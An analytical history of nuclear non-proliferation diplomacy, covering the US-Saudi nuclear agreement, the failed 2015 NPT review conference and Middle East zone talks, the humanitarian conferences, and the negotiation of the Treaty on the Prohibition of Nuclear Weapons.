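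The arrangement between the United States and Saudi Arabia provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment, after which the two governments could agree to build a plant in Saudi Arabia, possibly with American technology. The plant could enrich uranium to 5%, or to as much as 20% after another study. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible".

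Instead of the protocol, Saudi Arabia would accept a separate safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out at "covered sites" where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, has gone through the text:

| | Comprehensive agreement only | With the US-Saudi safeguards agreement | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits | Limited, and mostly to agreed points in declared plants | At covered sites, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already there | Similar notice, at any nuclear site in the country |
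| Factories making nuclear equipment | Need not declare them | Must declare work connected with the agreement | Must declare all work on listed equipment |
| Uranium mines | Outside inspection | Apparently outside, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone | Must declare them and admit inspectors |
| Suspicion about an undeclared place | Special inspection only | Consultation between the two governments and the IAEA | The IAEA can ask for access as a routine matter |

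The Saudi safeguards agreement borrows much from the protocol, including the two hours' notice, and would give the IAEA more information than it gets now. Some specialists view the deal more favorably, including Nephew (2026) in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*. Supporters also say that Russia or China would otherwise sell Saudi Arabia the same things with fewer checks, though neither has supplied it with enrichment technology. But the protocol exists mainly to find secret plants, and this was the strongest American argument for it. The Saudi agreement is weakest on this point because a secret plant would not be on its list of covered sites.

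It is also hard to reconcile with the NSG's 2011 rule, which the United States had promoted. The administration's unclassified assessment does not discuss the conflict. Its lawyers could cite the clause written for Argentina and Brazil, since the clause does not limit "appropriate" arrangements to regional ones and the IAEA's Board would have to approve the safeguards agreement. But they would have to explain what "pending this" means for a country that has refused a protocol. The exporters accepted loose wording in 2011 because they trusted Argentina and Brazil, and that wording may now help a country with no comparable record.

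Other buyers of nuclear technology will notice that the United States no longer insists on an Additional Protocol in Saudi Arabia. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but that agreement lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. Brazil, which the United States is urging to sign a protocol, can now cite the Saudi terms and point out that Argentine inspectors have checked its enrichment plants for three decades.

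### Where Congress left it

President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. Such an agreement takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless both chambers pass a resolution against it, which the president can veto. House Democrats introduced a resolution in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*, Reuters). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, Rubio's co-author on the earlier bill, followed in October.

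On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up their resolution. Three Republicans, Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, voted with most of the Democrats. In *Senate rejects bid to block US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), Al-Monitor expected that the administration could now bring the 30-year agreement into force before the end of the month.

The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress could still obstruct the agreement through legislation, oversight and the budget, as AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) points out. For example, Congress could make the protocol a condition of export licences, though Trump could veto that as well. Trump has also said that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords and recognise Israel, but the agreement's text does not mention this condition. The IAEA's Board of Governors must also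 approve the safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work can begin.

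## Agreement in 2010, breakdown in 2015

In May 2010 the NPT's parties adopted a final document with 64 agreed actions, their first in ten years. In May 2015 they failed to agree on another because of a few paragraphs about a conference on the Middle East. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the text, while the Non-Aligned Movement said it would have accepted it. Between the two meetings, a growing number of governments had started to discuss nuclear weapons outside the treaty, in conferences where no government had a veto.

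### Why the parties agreed in 2010

The American position had changed since 2005, when the Bush administration refused to endorse either the five nuclear powers' "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals or the thirteen steps of 2000. In Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons, and a year later he signed New START with Russia. The 2010 document reaffirmed the undertaking and the "continued validity" of the thirteen steps.

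Other governments were worried enough to compromise. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016), the failed 2005 review conference, two North Korean nuclear tests, the American nuclear deal with India and Iran's hidden nuclear work had made the treaty look close to collapse.

The NAM settled for much less than it wanted. It had asked for the elimination of all nuclear weapons by 2025 and for talks on a convention banning them. The outcome document sets no such deadline and only notes the UN Secretary-General's proposal to consider a convention. Egypt, speaking for the movement, said it had decided to "take advantage of the emerging goodwill" and treat the text as the basis for a deal in later years, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Adopts Outcome Document at Last Moment* (2010).

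Once the United States returned to the promises of 2000, most states without nuclear weapons accepted them again, still without a deadline. This fits the view that the American retreat from those promises caused the 2005 conference to fail. But the United States also made a concession on the Middle East, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the Middle East agreement with making consensus possible. Without it, Egypt might well have blocked the disarmament plan.

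The president also made agreement easier by separating the action plan from the review of the previous five years. The parties adopted the plan but only took note of the article-by-article review, so no state had to endorse criticism of its own conduct.

### The action plan

Twenty-two of the 64 actions dealt with disarmament, and the rest with inspections, exports and nuclear energy. They included encouragement, but no obligation, to accept the Additional Protocol. The wording on disarmament was firm about the goal and loose about the steps. By 2015 the main promises had fared as follows:

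| Promise in 2010 | Position by the 2015 conference |
|---|---|
| The United States and Russia would seek early entry into force of New START | In force since February 2011 |
| The five would "promptly engage" on smaller stockpiles, a smaller role for nuclear weapons and lower alert levels, and report in 2014 | They had met every year and filed reports in a common format, and had produced a glossary of nuclear terms |
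| The nuclear-weapon states would ratify the test ban treaty "with all expediency" | The United States and China had not ratified |
| The Conference on Disarmament should immediately start talks on a fissile material ban | It had not started |

The five nuclear-weapon states had kept the promises that mostly required them to meet and report. New START did limit American and Russian strategic weapons, but the two presidents had signed it before the conference opened.

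In the plan, the parties expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" and reaffirmed that all states must comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. The sentence attracted little notice at the time. The treaty's preamble had mentioned the devastation of a nuclear war, but no earlier review conference had agreed on such a statement. The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged governments that April to put human suffering at the centre of the debate, and Switzerland had pressed for the wording. The five nuclear-weapon states had accepted it, so they could hardly object in principle when other governments proposed to study the humanitarian consequences of using nuclear weapons.

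### A conference promised for 2012

The other new element was a plan for the Middle East. Fifteen years after the 1995 resolution called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction there, no one had held even a preliminary meeting. Under the 2010 document, the UN Secretary-General and the resolution's three sponsors (the United States, Britain and Russia) were to convene a conference in 2012. All states of the region were to attend, meaning the 22 members of the Arab League, Iran and Israel.

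Under the mandate, the zone was to rest on "arrangements freely arrived at by the States of the region", but Israel had not joined the NPT and had no part in the decision. Its government called the resolution "deeply flawed and hypocritical" and said that Israel, as a non-party to the NPT, was not bound by it (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel calls agreement "deeply flawed and hypocritical"*). The next day, DW (2010) quoted Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu as saying that Israel would not attend.

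The United States undercut the plan on the day it accepted it. The document named Israel and called its accession to the treaty important. The American delegate regretted that Israel was named and said this had "seriously jeopardized" American efforts to arrange a successful conference. James Jones, Obama's national security adviser, added that the meeting would take place only when all countries felt confident that they could attend, according to UNIDIR's *The Consultations in Glion and Geneva* (2023), a timeline of the talks that followed. Arab states believed they had a commitment with a date, but this condition gave Israel control over whether the conference took place at all.

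Israel and the Arab states, led by Egypt, disagreed about whether peace or disarmament should come first. The Academic Peace Orchestra Middle East (2017), a network of researchers on disarmament in the region, calls the Israeli position "Peace First" and the Arab position "Disarmament First". Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, wanted direct talks on regional security before it would discuss giving anything up. Egypt did not want a general security dialogue, because the 1995 resolution was about weapons and the talks could go on for years without addressing Israel's. Both sides had reasonable fears. Israel had fought several wars with its neighbours, and some NPT members in the region had run secret weapons programmes. Egypt had kept its promise not to build nuclear weapons, while neighbouring Israel had never made that promise.

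### How the conference slipped away

The organisers took nearly seventeen months to appoint a facilitator, partly because one party or another rejected the first candidates. In October 2011 they chose Jaakko Laajava, a senior Finnish diplomat, and named Finland as host. Laajava and his team visited nearly every capital in the region but made little progress.

Kane, who was the UN's disarmament chief at the time and one of the organisers, gives an unusually frank account of what came next (Kane 2023). By the summer of 2012, she writes, the United States had evidently decided against a conference that year, especially with a presidential election in November. At a dinner in New York on 26 October, Laajava proposed delaying the conference. Kane and the Russian negotiator, Mikhail Ulyanov, opposed this. On 8 November the American official Thomas Countryman insisted on announcing a deferral before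 anyone had consulted the Arab states, and warned that the United States would otherwise announce it alone. Kane and Ulyanov wanted the announcement to promise a conference in 2013, but Countryman refused.

On 23 November the United States announced that the conference could not take place, citing conditions in the Middle East and disagreement among the region's states. Russia replied a day later that a delay could be justified only if those states agreed to it and a new date was fixed, but there was no new date.

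The League of Arab States (2015) later complained that the organisers had announced the postponement without consulting Arab governments. This is not quite fair, since Kane had sounded out several senior Arab delegates, and Laajava had agreed to go to Cairo to seek their governments' consent. But the delegates had told Kane they were unhappy and had suggested starting the process with a lower-level meeting in Helsinki that December. The United States announced the postponement despite their objections. In January 2013 the League's foreign ministers called the postponement a breach of obligations.

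On 29 April 2013 Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting for the next review conference. Egypt seems not to have warned its allies, and the other Arab delegates stayed. Earlier that month the United States, Britain and France had argued in another UN body that a small delay did not call the whole treaty's credibility into question.

### Five rounds of talks in Switzerland

The organisers then tried informal consultations, which Russia had first suggested in May 2012, according to Ulyanov's *A Missed Opportunity* (2023). Between October 2013 and June 2014, Israeli and Arab officials met three times in the Swiss village of Glion and twice in Geneva. They had not discussed the subject face to face since the 1990s. Israel came to every round, despite Netanyahu's refusal in 2010. Iran attended only the first.

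Kane recalls that Israel began to back out in April 2013 because people were calling the consultations "preparatory", which implied that a conference would follow. The Arab League, by contrast, wanted the talks to cover only the conference's agenda and arrangements, and after the first round it complained of an open meeting without an agenda. At the second round Laajava circulated a list of possible topics, which some Arab delegates rejected as beyond his authority.

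The process gradually stopped after June 2014. The Arab side turned down a proposal for smaller meetings in Nicosia and then an invitation to Geneva in November, saying it had too little notice. In August 2014, US Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to the Arab League that the United States could not force Israel to attend a conference. UNIDIR records further contacts but no sixth round.

Both sides therefore contributed to the conference's failure, though not equally. The Arab states had a written promise that it would be held. The United States had accepted that promise, then postponed the conference without offering another date. The Arab states were wrong to refuse to widen the agenda if they wanted Israel to attend, since Israel was the only government in the region that had to be persuaded. But Egypt had learned from experience that an open-ended process would probably stay open-ended.

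### The convening terms of 2015

When the next review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2015, the Arab states brought a proposal meant to prevent another postponement. It excluded the three sponsors and put the Secretary-General in sole charge. *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2015) calls the proposal an "extreme opening position" and an early sign of how hard agreement would be.

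Russia sought a compromise, drawing largely on Egyptian ideas. The Russian Federation's *Conference on the establishment of a Middle East zone* (2015), a working paper of 14 May, restored a role for the sponsors in the preparations but kept a firm date. The review conference's president, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, used much of the Russian text in the draft final document she gave delegates early on the last day. The 2015 NPT Review Conference (2015) later issued the draft as a working paper.

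| | 2010 mandate | Arab proposal | Russian paper | President's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | Secretary-General and the three sponsors | Secretary-General | Secretary-General | Secretary-General |
| Deadline | 2012 | 180 days after the review conference | 1 March 2016 | 1 March 2016 |
| Purpose | To discuss establishing a zone | To start work on a treaty | To start negotiating a treaty | To start negotiating a treaty |
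| If the region cannot agree beforehand | No provision | No postponement | Invitations go out after 15 January anyway | No postponement, but no procedure given |

The main dispute was over the last row. Under the draft, the region's states would first try to agree on an agenda, and the conference would open within 45 days of agreement. All substantive decisions, before and during the conference, needed consensus among these states, so Israel could have blocked any decision about a treaty. But the draft also obliged the Secretary-General, the sponsors and all other parties to ensure that the conference was not postponed. It did not specify what would happen if Israel still refused the agenda by 1 March. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought the draft implied that the conference would go ahead.

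Egypt wanted the deadline for that reason, and the United States rejected it for the same reason. An Egyptian official told Davenport that "without deadlines, no progress will be made" (*Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting*, 2015). Rose Gottemoeller, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, objected to an "arbitrary deadline" and blamed Egypt by name for refusing to compromise. She said Washington would have endorsed the rest of the document. Britain also called the zone the stumbling block. Canada complained that delegates had received the proposal at two in the morning and that it sought to impose an outcome on everyone, including Israel. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu thanked the United States the next day.

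Iran, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked for a break to allow more talks. The meeting resumed an hour later with nothing changed. According to the United Nations' *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as Positions Harden* (2015), Iran then said it was surprised that two of the treaty's depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts, would give up a final document to protect a single state outside the treaty.

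In *The 2015 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (2015), published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Rauf explains that the United States and Britain disliked being sidelined in the preparations for the Middle East conference and feared that Arab states would hold it over Israel's objections. He holds the states that rejected the draft responsible, and notes that NPT parties had opened a preparatory meeting in 2007 without an agreed agenda and settled it afterwards. However, they had also opened the 2005 review conference without an agreed agenda, and lost most of its time.

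The American objection had some substance, because a disarmament conference could not have disarmed the region's only nuclear-armed state without that state present. But the consensus rule would have protected Israel if it had attended, and the others could not have bound it to anything if it had stayed away. Israel's risk was political, because it would have had to either defend its position in public or be visibly absent. The United States gave up a document covering the whole treaty, including passages on inspections that it supported, to spare its ally that choice. Egypt could have kept the 2010 promise alive by accepting a softer date. Instead, the 2015 negotiations failed, and the United States declared that the mandate had expired.

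### The UN conference since 2019

Arab states then took the question to the UN General Assembly, where a proposal needs only a majority to pass. In December 2018 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to convene a conference on the zone in 2019 and to hold one every year until the region had concluded a treaty. The United States and Israel voted against the decision. Like the 2015 draft, it took the 1995 resolution as its basis and required consensus among the region's states.

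The first session met in New York in November 2019 under Jordan's presidency. The organisers skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and have since held a one-week session each November. Arab states and Iran take part, and Britain, China, France and Russia have come as observers. Israel and the United States have stayed away.

The conference has adopted rules of procedure and set up a working committee that meets between sessions. Delegates have discussed issues such as inspections, definitions and the right to peaceful nuclear technology, but they had not produced a treaty by the end of the sixth session, in November 2025. Arab states have so far not used the conference to impose terms on Israel, as some had feared, but Israel has not joined the talks, despite hopes that a fixed date would persuade it to. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that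 several governments said the latest war in the region had made progress on the zone more urgent.

### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

While the Middle East talks were stalling, other governments were following up the 2010 sentence on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Sixteen states signed the first joint statement on the subject in May 2012, and Norway, Mexico and Austria then each hosted a conference. Delegates heard evidence but did not negotiate, and each host wrote its own summary of the discussion, so no state could block the result.

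| Conference | Date | States attending, by the host's count | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | March 2013 | 127 | What a nuclear explosion does to people, and whether relief services could respond |
| Nayarit, Mexico | February 2014 | 146 | Longer-term effects on health, climate, food and the economy, and the risk of accidents |
| Vienna | December 2014 | 158 | Effects of nuclear testing, ways a weapon might go off by mistake, and gaps in the law |

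In Oslo, doctors, physicists and relief agencies described the blast, heat and radiation from a nuclear explosion over a city. The Norwegian chair concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims in the immediate aftermath, and that preparing to do so might be impossible. Hospitals near the explosion would be destroyed, and rescuers from outside would have to enter radioactive areas. The chair also concluded that the effects would cross borders.

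The Mexican conference opened with testimony from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Later speakers discussed effects beyond the blast zone. Scientists have modelled a war between India and Pakistan with about a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, and found that soot from burning cities could cool the climate and cut harvests on other continents. Such estimates depend heavily on how much soot rises and how long it stays up, but even a moderate effect would reach countries with no part in the war. Delegates also heard about past accidents and false alarms. Mexico's chair called for a legally binding instrument and declared that the process had reached a point of no return. Many participants, especially American allies, were not ready to go that far.

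In Vienna, people who had lived near test sites in Australia, the Marshall Islands and the United States spoke about illness and displacement. Experts described how human error, technical failure or a cyberattack could set off a weapon. In a session on law, speakers compared nuclear weapons with biological and chemical weapons, which treaties already prohibited.

The five nuclear-weapon states jointly refused to attend the Oslo conference, arguing that it would distract from practical steps towards disarmament. India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, attended. The five also stayed away from the Nayarit conference. The United States and Britain then attended the Vienna conference, but the American delegation made clear that it would not negotiate there. France and Russia stayed away, and China sent only an unofficial observer.

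According to Rauf, the five denied at the 2015 review conference that the meetings had produced any new information, and rejected the suggestion that their own weapons might explode by accident. They were partly right about the information, because most of the basic facts were old, although the climate models and accident records had improved. Physicians had warned since the 1980s that no health service could cope with a nuclear attack, and the theory of nuclear winter dates from the same decade.

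The NAM had long argued that the five nuclear-weapon states were breaking their side of a bargain, and the five could answer with figures for dismantled warheads or a narrow reading of Article VI. The new argument was that a nuclear war between two countries could ruin harvests in a third, which gave the third country a stake whether or not anyone had broken a promise. This argument also appealed to governments such as Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, which did not belong to the NAM and were hard to dismiss as enemies of the West.

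### The Austrian pledge

At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to "identify and pursue effective measures to fill the legal gap" for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons, and invited other states to join the pledge. The phrase "effective measures" came from Article VI of the NPT, so Austria could present the pledge as a way of carrying out the treaty. The pledge did not mention a ban treaty, and a government could support it without deciding what should fill the gap.

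Opponents denied that there was a gap. They argued that Article VI already set the goal and that countries lacked only the security conditions for reaching it. The pledge's supporters had a good point about the comparison with other weapons, but a new prohibition would bind only the states that joined it, and nuclear-armed states were unlikely to join.

Published totals for the pledge differ because endorsements arrived throughout the spring of 2015. The total in the president's draft was 93 parties, including the Latin American and Caribbean states, which had endorsed the pledge as a bloc. On the closing day Austria's delegate put the number above 107, and the final total was 127. More states, 159 in all, joined a broader statement on humanitarian consequences that Austria read to the conference.

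Australia read a rival statement for 26 states, many of them umbrella states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. They accepted that using nuclear weapons would have terrible consequences but preferred "building blocks", smaller steps that nuclear-armed states might agree to. Rauf counts some 30 states without nuclear weapons that resisted demands to speed up disarmament. The dispute therefore also divided the states that had renounced nuclear weapons, according to whether they had such protection.

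### What the draft offered on disarmament

The conference spent most of its four weeks on disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition and its supporters offered several ways to fill the gap, including a full convention with inspections, a simple ban, and a framework of linked agreements. The NAM proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 2030 in three five-year phases. The five nuclear-weapon states rejected all these proposals. SIPRI (2015) reported during the conference that they were still uncomfortable with the benchmarks, timelines and humanitarian passages in a revised text.

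Feroukhi's draft gave each side something. It took note of the three humanitarian conferences and the pledge, and it affirmed that the use of nuclear weapons would have graver consequences than many parties had understood. It promised "concrete benchmarks and timelines", but nearly all its measures had no dates. Those that did were mostly about reporting. The five nuclear-weapon states were to submit figures on warheads and fissile material in 2017 and 2019, but only where national security allowed.

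The draft also recommended that the General Assembly set up a working group on effective measures, including a possible "stand-alone instrument". This was close to what the pledge's supporters wanted, but the group was to work by consensus, so any nuclear-armed state that took part could have stopped it from recommending a ban.

Delegates also disliked how the text had come about. In the last week, Feroukhi had moved the hardest bargaining to private meetings of about 20 delegations. Thailand and Singapore, which were not among them, complained that paragraphs already agreed had disappeared from the draft.

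Austria said the result fell "dramatically short", and Indonesia said it would not accept a repetition of old promises. It is unclear whether any state would have blocked it on those grounds. Rauf thinks some states were relieved that the Americans spared them from having to object, and that the draft might have failed anyway. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies saw no state without nuclear weapons ready to break consensus over disarmament. The Center's view is more convincing, because the NAM, the Arab Group and Brazil all said they would have joined the consensus, even though Brazil had endorsed Austria's criticism. Such statements were easy to make once the document had failed, but they fit the NAM's willingness to settle for a modest text in 2010.

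### How the failure helped the case for a ban

The movement for a ban began before the failure of 2015. All three humanitarian conferences and the pledge came earlier, and the conferences began while the parties had an agreed action plan. Adopting another weak plan would probably not have stopped governments that had become impatient under the first one.

The two disputes also had different causes. The Middle East section failed because the United States would not accept a deadline that put pressure on Israel, while the humanitarian campaign grew out of slow disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt was active in both, but most of the pledge's supporters had no direct interest in the zone.

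The failure mattered mainly because it weakened the argument for waiting. American allies had been telling impatient governments to work through the NPT, where nuclear-armed states took part and progress would be slow but real. The impatient governments had been willing to accept a draft with almost no deadlines for disarmament, but two nuclear-weapon states rejected it over a different subject, for the sake of a country outside the treaty. On the closing day, according to the United Nations, Costa Rica's delegate argued that the humanitarian meetings had made disarmament more democratic while the NPT lagged behind.

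Adopting the draft would also have committed supporters of a ban to a working group that proceeded by consensus. Because the parties did not adopt it, those supporters were free to ask for a different kind of group. In December 2015 the General Assembly set up a working group that could decide by majority, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away from it.

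## Negotiating the ban treaty, 2016 and 2017

The General Assembly created a working group in December 2015, and within nine months the group recommended negotiating a ban. A conference in New York adopted the treaty in July 2017. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from both the working group and the conference and could not block either. They still influenced the text, because the negotiators kept adjusting it for governments that might one day join.

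### Leaving the consensus bodies

Until then, most disarmament talks had taken place where any one state could stop them, as at the NPT review conferences and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The General Assembly votes. Hach (2025), in *Rule & Resistance in the Nuclear Order*, a German study based partly on interviews with diplomats and campaigners, follows the attempts to move the subject there:

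- In 2005 Brazil, Canada, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed committees under the Assembly's rules to discuss the topics stuck in Geneva. The nuclear-weapon states objected, as did some other governments that preferred consensus, and the sponsors never asked for a vote.
- In 2011 Austria, Mexico and Norway proposed a working group on the same topics, then withdrew the idea.
- In 2012 the three tried again with more sponsors and won by 147 votes to 4, with 31 abstentions. Only France, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against.

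The group met in 2013. It could have voted on its report but chose to adopt it by consensus, so the report left open whether a ban should come before or after disarmament.

In July 2015, two months after the review conference failed, Austria invited Ireland, Mexico and South Africa to plan the next step. Some supporters of a ban wanted to negotiate outside the UN, as the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had done, but many Latin American and non-aligned governments would negotiate only within it. A new working group under the General Assembly's rules suited both camps because it had the UN's authority and no state could veto its decisions.

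Iran then proposed a rival group that would work strictly by consensus, a rule it had used to protect itself in 2005. Some European allies of the United States liked the idea, but neither they nor the five nuclear-weapon states would back it. Iran withdrew its draft when Israel asked for a vote. Mexico's version passed by 138 votes to 12, with 34 abstentions.

### The working group votes

The group met in Geneva in February, May and August 2016. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, but their allies came. Australia coordinated 20 states, nearly all of them American allies, in arguing against a ban. Ireland said the meeting had a chance for a debate "open to all and blockable by none".

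By August the two sides disagreed mainly about one sentence in the draft report, which said that a majority supported a negotiating conference in 2017. Australia disputed this, and the African, Southeast Asian and Latin American groups responded by confirming their support. The evening before the last day, the Thai chairman invited the opposing delegations to his residence and told them he would serve dinner once they had agreed. The conference's supporters accepted a vaguer phrase, "widespread support".

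The next day Australia's ambassador, who had consulted Canberra, said that his country could not accept the report after all. Guatemala asked for the stronger wording back. South Africa requested a break, during which the supporters rewrote the paragraph so that the group itself recommended a conference. The report passed by 68 votes to 22, with 13 abstentions. Hach thinks the negotiations would probably have gone ahead without this recommendation. But Australia had given up a compromise that favoured its own side, which showed the supporters that they could win a vote.

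The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the mandate on 27 October 2016 by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, according to Reif's *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks* (2016). The full Assembly postponed its vote because of the cost, according to the United Nations. On 23 December it adopted the resolution, *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (UN General Assembly, 2017), by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The totals were lower because 16 fewer states took part. The resolution called for a "legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons" and applied the Assembly's rules of procedure unless the conference agreed otherwise, according to excerpts in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *UN First Committee passes resolutions to advance nuclear disarmament and FMCT* (2016).

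### A short ban or a full disarmament treaty

The supporters had disagreed for years about what kind of treaty to write. The NAM's traditional goal was a nuclear weapons convention, which would ban the weapons and set out how to dismantle them, in what order and under whose inspection. Costa Rica and Malaysia had submitted a draft convention to the UN. A convention would have dealt with the hardest problem, how a state can disarm without fearing that its rivals have secretly kept some weapons. But the nuclear-armed states would have had to take part, because only they know how their warheads are built and stored, and they were unlikely to follow a dismantling schedule that others had written. They could therefore prevent a convention by staying away from the talks.

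A short ban treaty did not need the nuclear-armed states, because states without nuclear weapons could agree at once that the weapons were illegal for all who joined and leave dismantling for later. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions had started without several major military powers. Brazil argued in the working group that, in disarmament, treating universal membership as an aim of a treaty had worked better than making it a precondition. Costa Rica and Malaysia added that a norm can affect the behaviour of states that reject it.

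American allies replied that "simply banning nuclear weapons will not lead to their elimination". That is true, but most supporters of a ban did not claim that it would. Ritchie and Egeland (2018), in *The Diplomacy of Resistance*, explain that many supporters saw the absence of the nuclear-armed states as essential to their purpose. They wanted to change how governments and publics regarded the weapons, and a treaty that its opponents had helped to write would have been too weak to do this.

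Brazil persuaded the two camps to accept a ban first and agreements on elimination and inspection later. Kenya, Sri Lanka and other governments that had insisted on a convention could accept the ban as a first step. The compromise also brought in Pacific states such as Fiji and Samoa, which cared most about the damage from nuclear testing.

### Four weeks in New York

The conference met from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017, with Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica as president. Hach counts 135 participating states. No nuclear-armed state came, and the Netherlands was the only umbrella state to attend. Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference, did not attend. At a preparatory meeting in February, Iran had again asked for decisions to be made by consensus and again failed to secure this.

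Most delegations arrived in March without worked-out positions, and real bargaining started only in June. The president circulated drafts on 22 May, 27 June and 3 July. In the last phase, 20 to 30 delegations did most of the negotiating in small closed groups, which excluded the campaigners who had helped bring about the conference. The conference was funded with money the Conference on Disarmament had not spent, and nobody was confident of getting a second session. Governments therefore gave up clauses within days when they might otherwise have held out for months.

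On 7 July the conference adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining (SIPRI, 2017). The Netherlands cast the only vote against, having asked for a recorded vote to register its opposition. The Dutch government took part only because its parliament, after a public campaign, had told it to. It said that the treaty conflicted with its NATO obligations and lacked adequate means of verification. Sweden voted in favour but said at the time that parts of the text did not meet its wishes (Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, 2017). Switzerland also voted in favour despite reservations about the text.

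### What Article 1 forbids

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) runs to ten pages. Under Article 1, each party promises never to:

- develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons
- transfer them, or receive them or control over them
- use them or threaten to use them
- assist, encourage or induce anyone to do any of these things, or seek such help
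- allow anyone to station them on its territory

The NPT already forbids non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The last three items go further and matter most to American allies. A country such as Germany could join while hosting American bombs, but it would have to have them removed promptly. An umbrella state with no bombs on its soil might breach the clause on assistance by helping to plan the use of its ally's weapons.

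Several delegations wanted the treaty to be more explicit, and they mostly lost:

| Proposal | Among those in favour | Among those against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban threats to use the weapons | Algeria, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, South Africa | Austria, Mexico | Included |
| Name planning and preparation for nuclear use | Indonesia, Iran, Thailand, Uganda | Austria | Left out |
| Ban the transit of weapons through a party's territory | Cuba, Ecuador, Kazakhstan, Nigeria | Austria, New Zealand, Singapore | Left out |
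| Ban the financing of weapons | Ecuador, Egypt, Guatemala, Thailand | Austria, Ireland, Mexico, South Africa | Left out |
| Cover computer simulations and laboratory tests without a nuclear explosion | Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Vietnam | Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Sweden | The treaty says "test" and does not define it |
| Allow no withdrawal | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa | Austria, Egypt, Iran, Sweden | Withdrawal allowed, on a year's notice |

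Austria had done more than almost any other government to bring the treaty about, yet it opposed all of these additions. It argued that a broad clause on planning would make it easier for American allies to reject the treaty and harder for them to join if they later gave up nuclear protection. Hach found that delegations with closer ties to the United States generally preferred a narrower text. The concession may not have achieved much, because the clause on assistance is still an obstacle for NATO members, according to several legal opinions.

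### Two ways in for a nuclear-armed state

Under the first draft, a nuclear-armed state would disarm and then join. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa wanted to let states join before they had finished disarming. South Africa, which had dismantled its own bombs, proposed offering both routes.

A state that destroys its weapons before joining must cooperate with an international authority that verifies that the whole programme has permanently ended. A state that joins while it still has weapons must take them off operational status immediately. Within 60 days it must submit a plan, with deadlines, for destroying them and dismantling or converting the factories. The state negotiates this plan with the authority, and the treaty's members must then approve it. A state that only hosts another country's weapons must have them removed promptly. The conference had no time to work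 out realistic final deadlines for destruction and removal, so it left the members to set them at their first meeting.

The treaty does not name the authority. The IAEA was the obvious candidate, and the conference president had invited its director general to attend. The five nuclear-weapon states and some of their allies pressed him to stay away, and he did. Without the agency present, the negotiators could not give it new tasks. The treaty therefore sets out how a nuclear-armed government can join but leaves the most difficult part, the inspection of warheads and weapons factories, almost entirely to future talks.

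### Victims and contaminated land

Articles 6 and 7 of the ban treaty have no counterpart in the NPT. Each party to the ban treaty must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction who have been harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. Other parties must help if they are able to.

This puts the main duty on the country that suffered the explosions. The Marshall Islands, Fiji, Egypt and others objected that the states that had carried out the tests should pay. Brazil, Ireland, the Caribbean states and the Red Cross replied that a government is responsible for its own citizens, and that duties placed on absent states would help nobody. The affected states eventually agreed, and in return the treaty says that any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist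 affected states, whose own duties do not cancel anyone else's. But the United States is not a party, so the Marshall Islands could not use this clause to get money from it.

### Entry into force and the link to the NPT

The treaty was to take effect 90 days after any 50 states had ratified it, so no single country could hold it up as several have held up the test ban treaty. Members may not attach reservations like those that weakened the promises to nuclear-weapon-free zones. They can amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and no group of members has a veto. A member may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but only after 12 months, compared with three months under the NPT, and not while it is at war.

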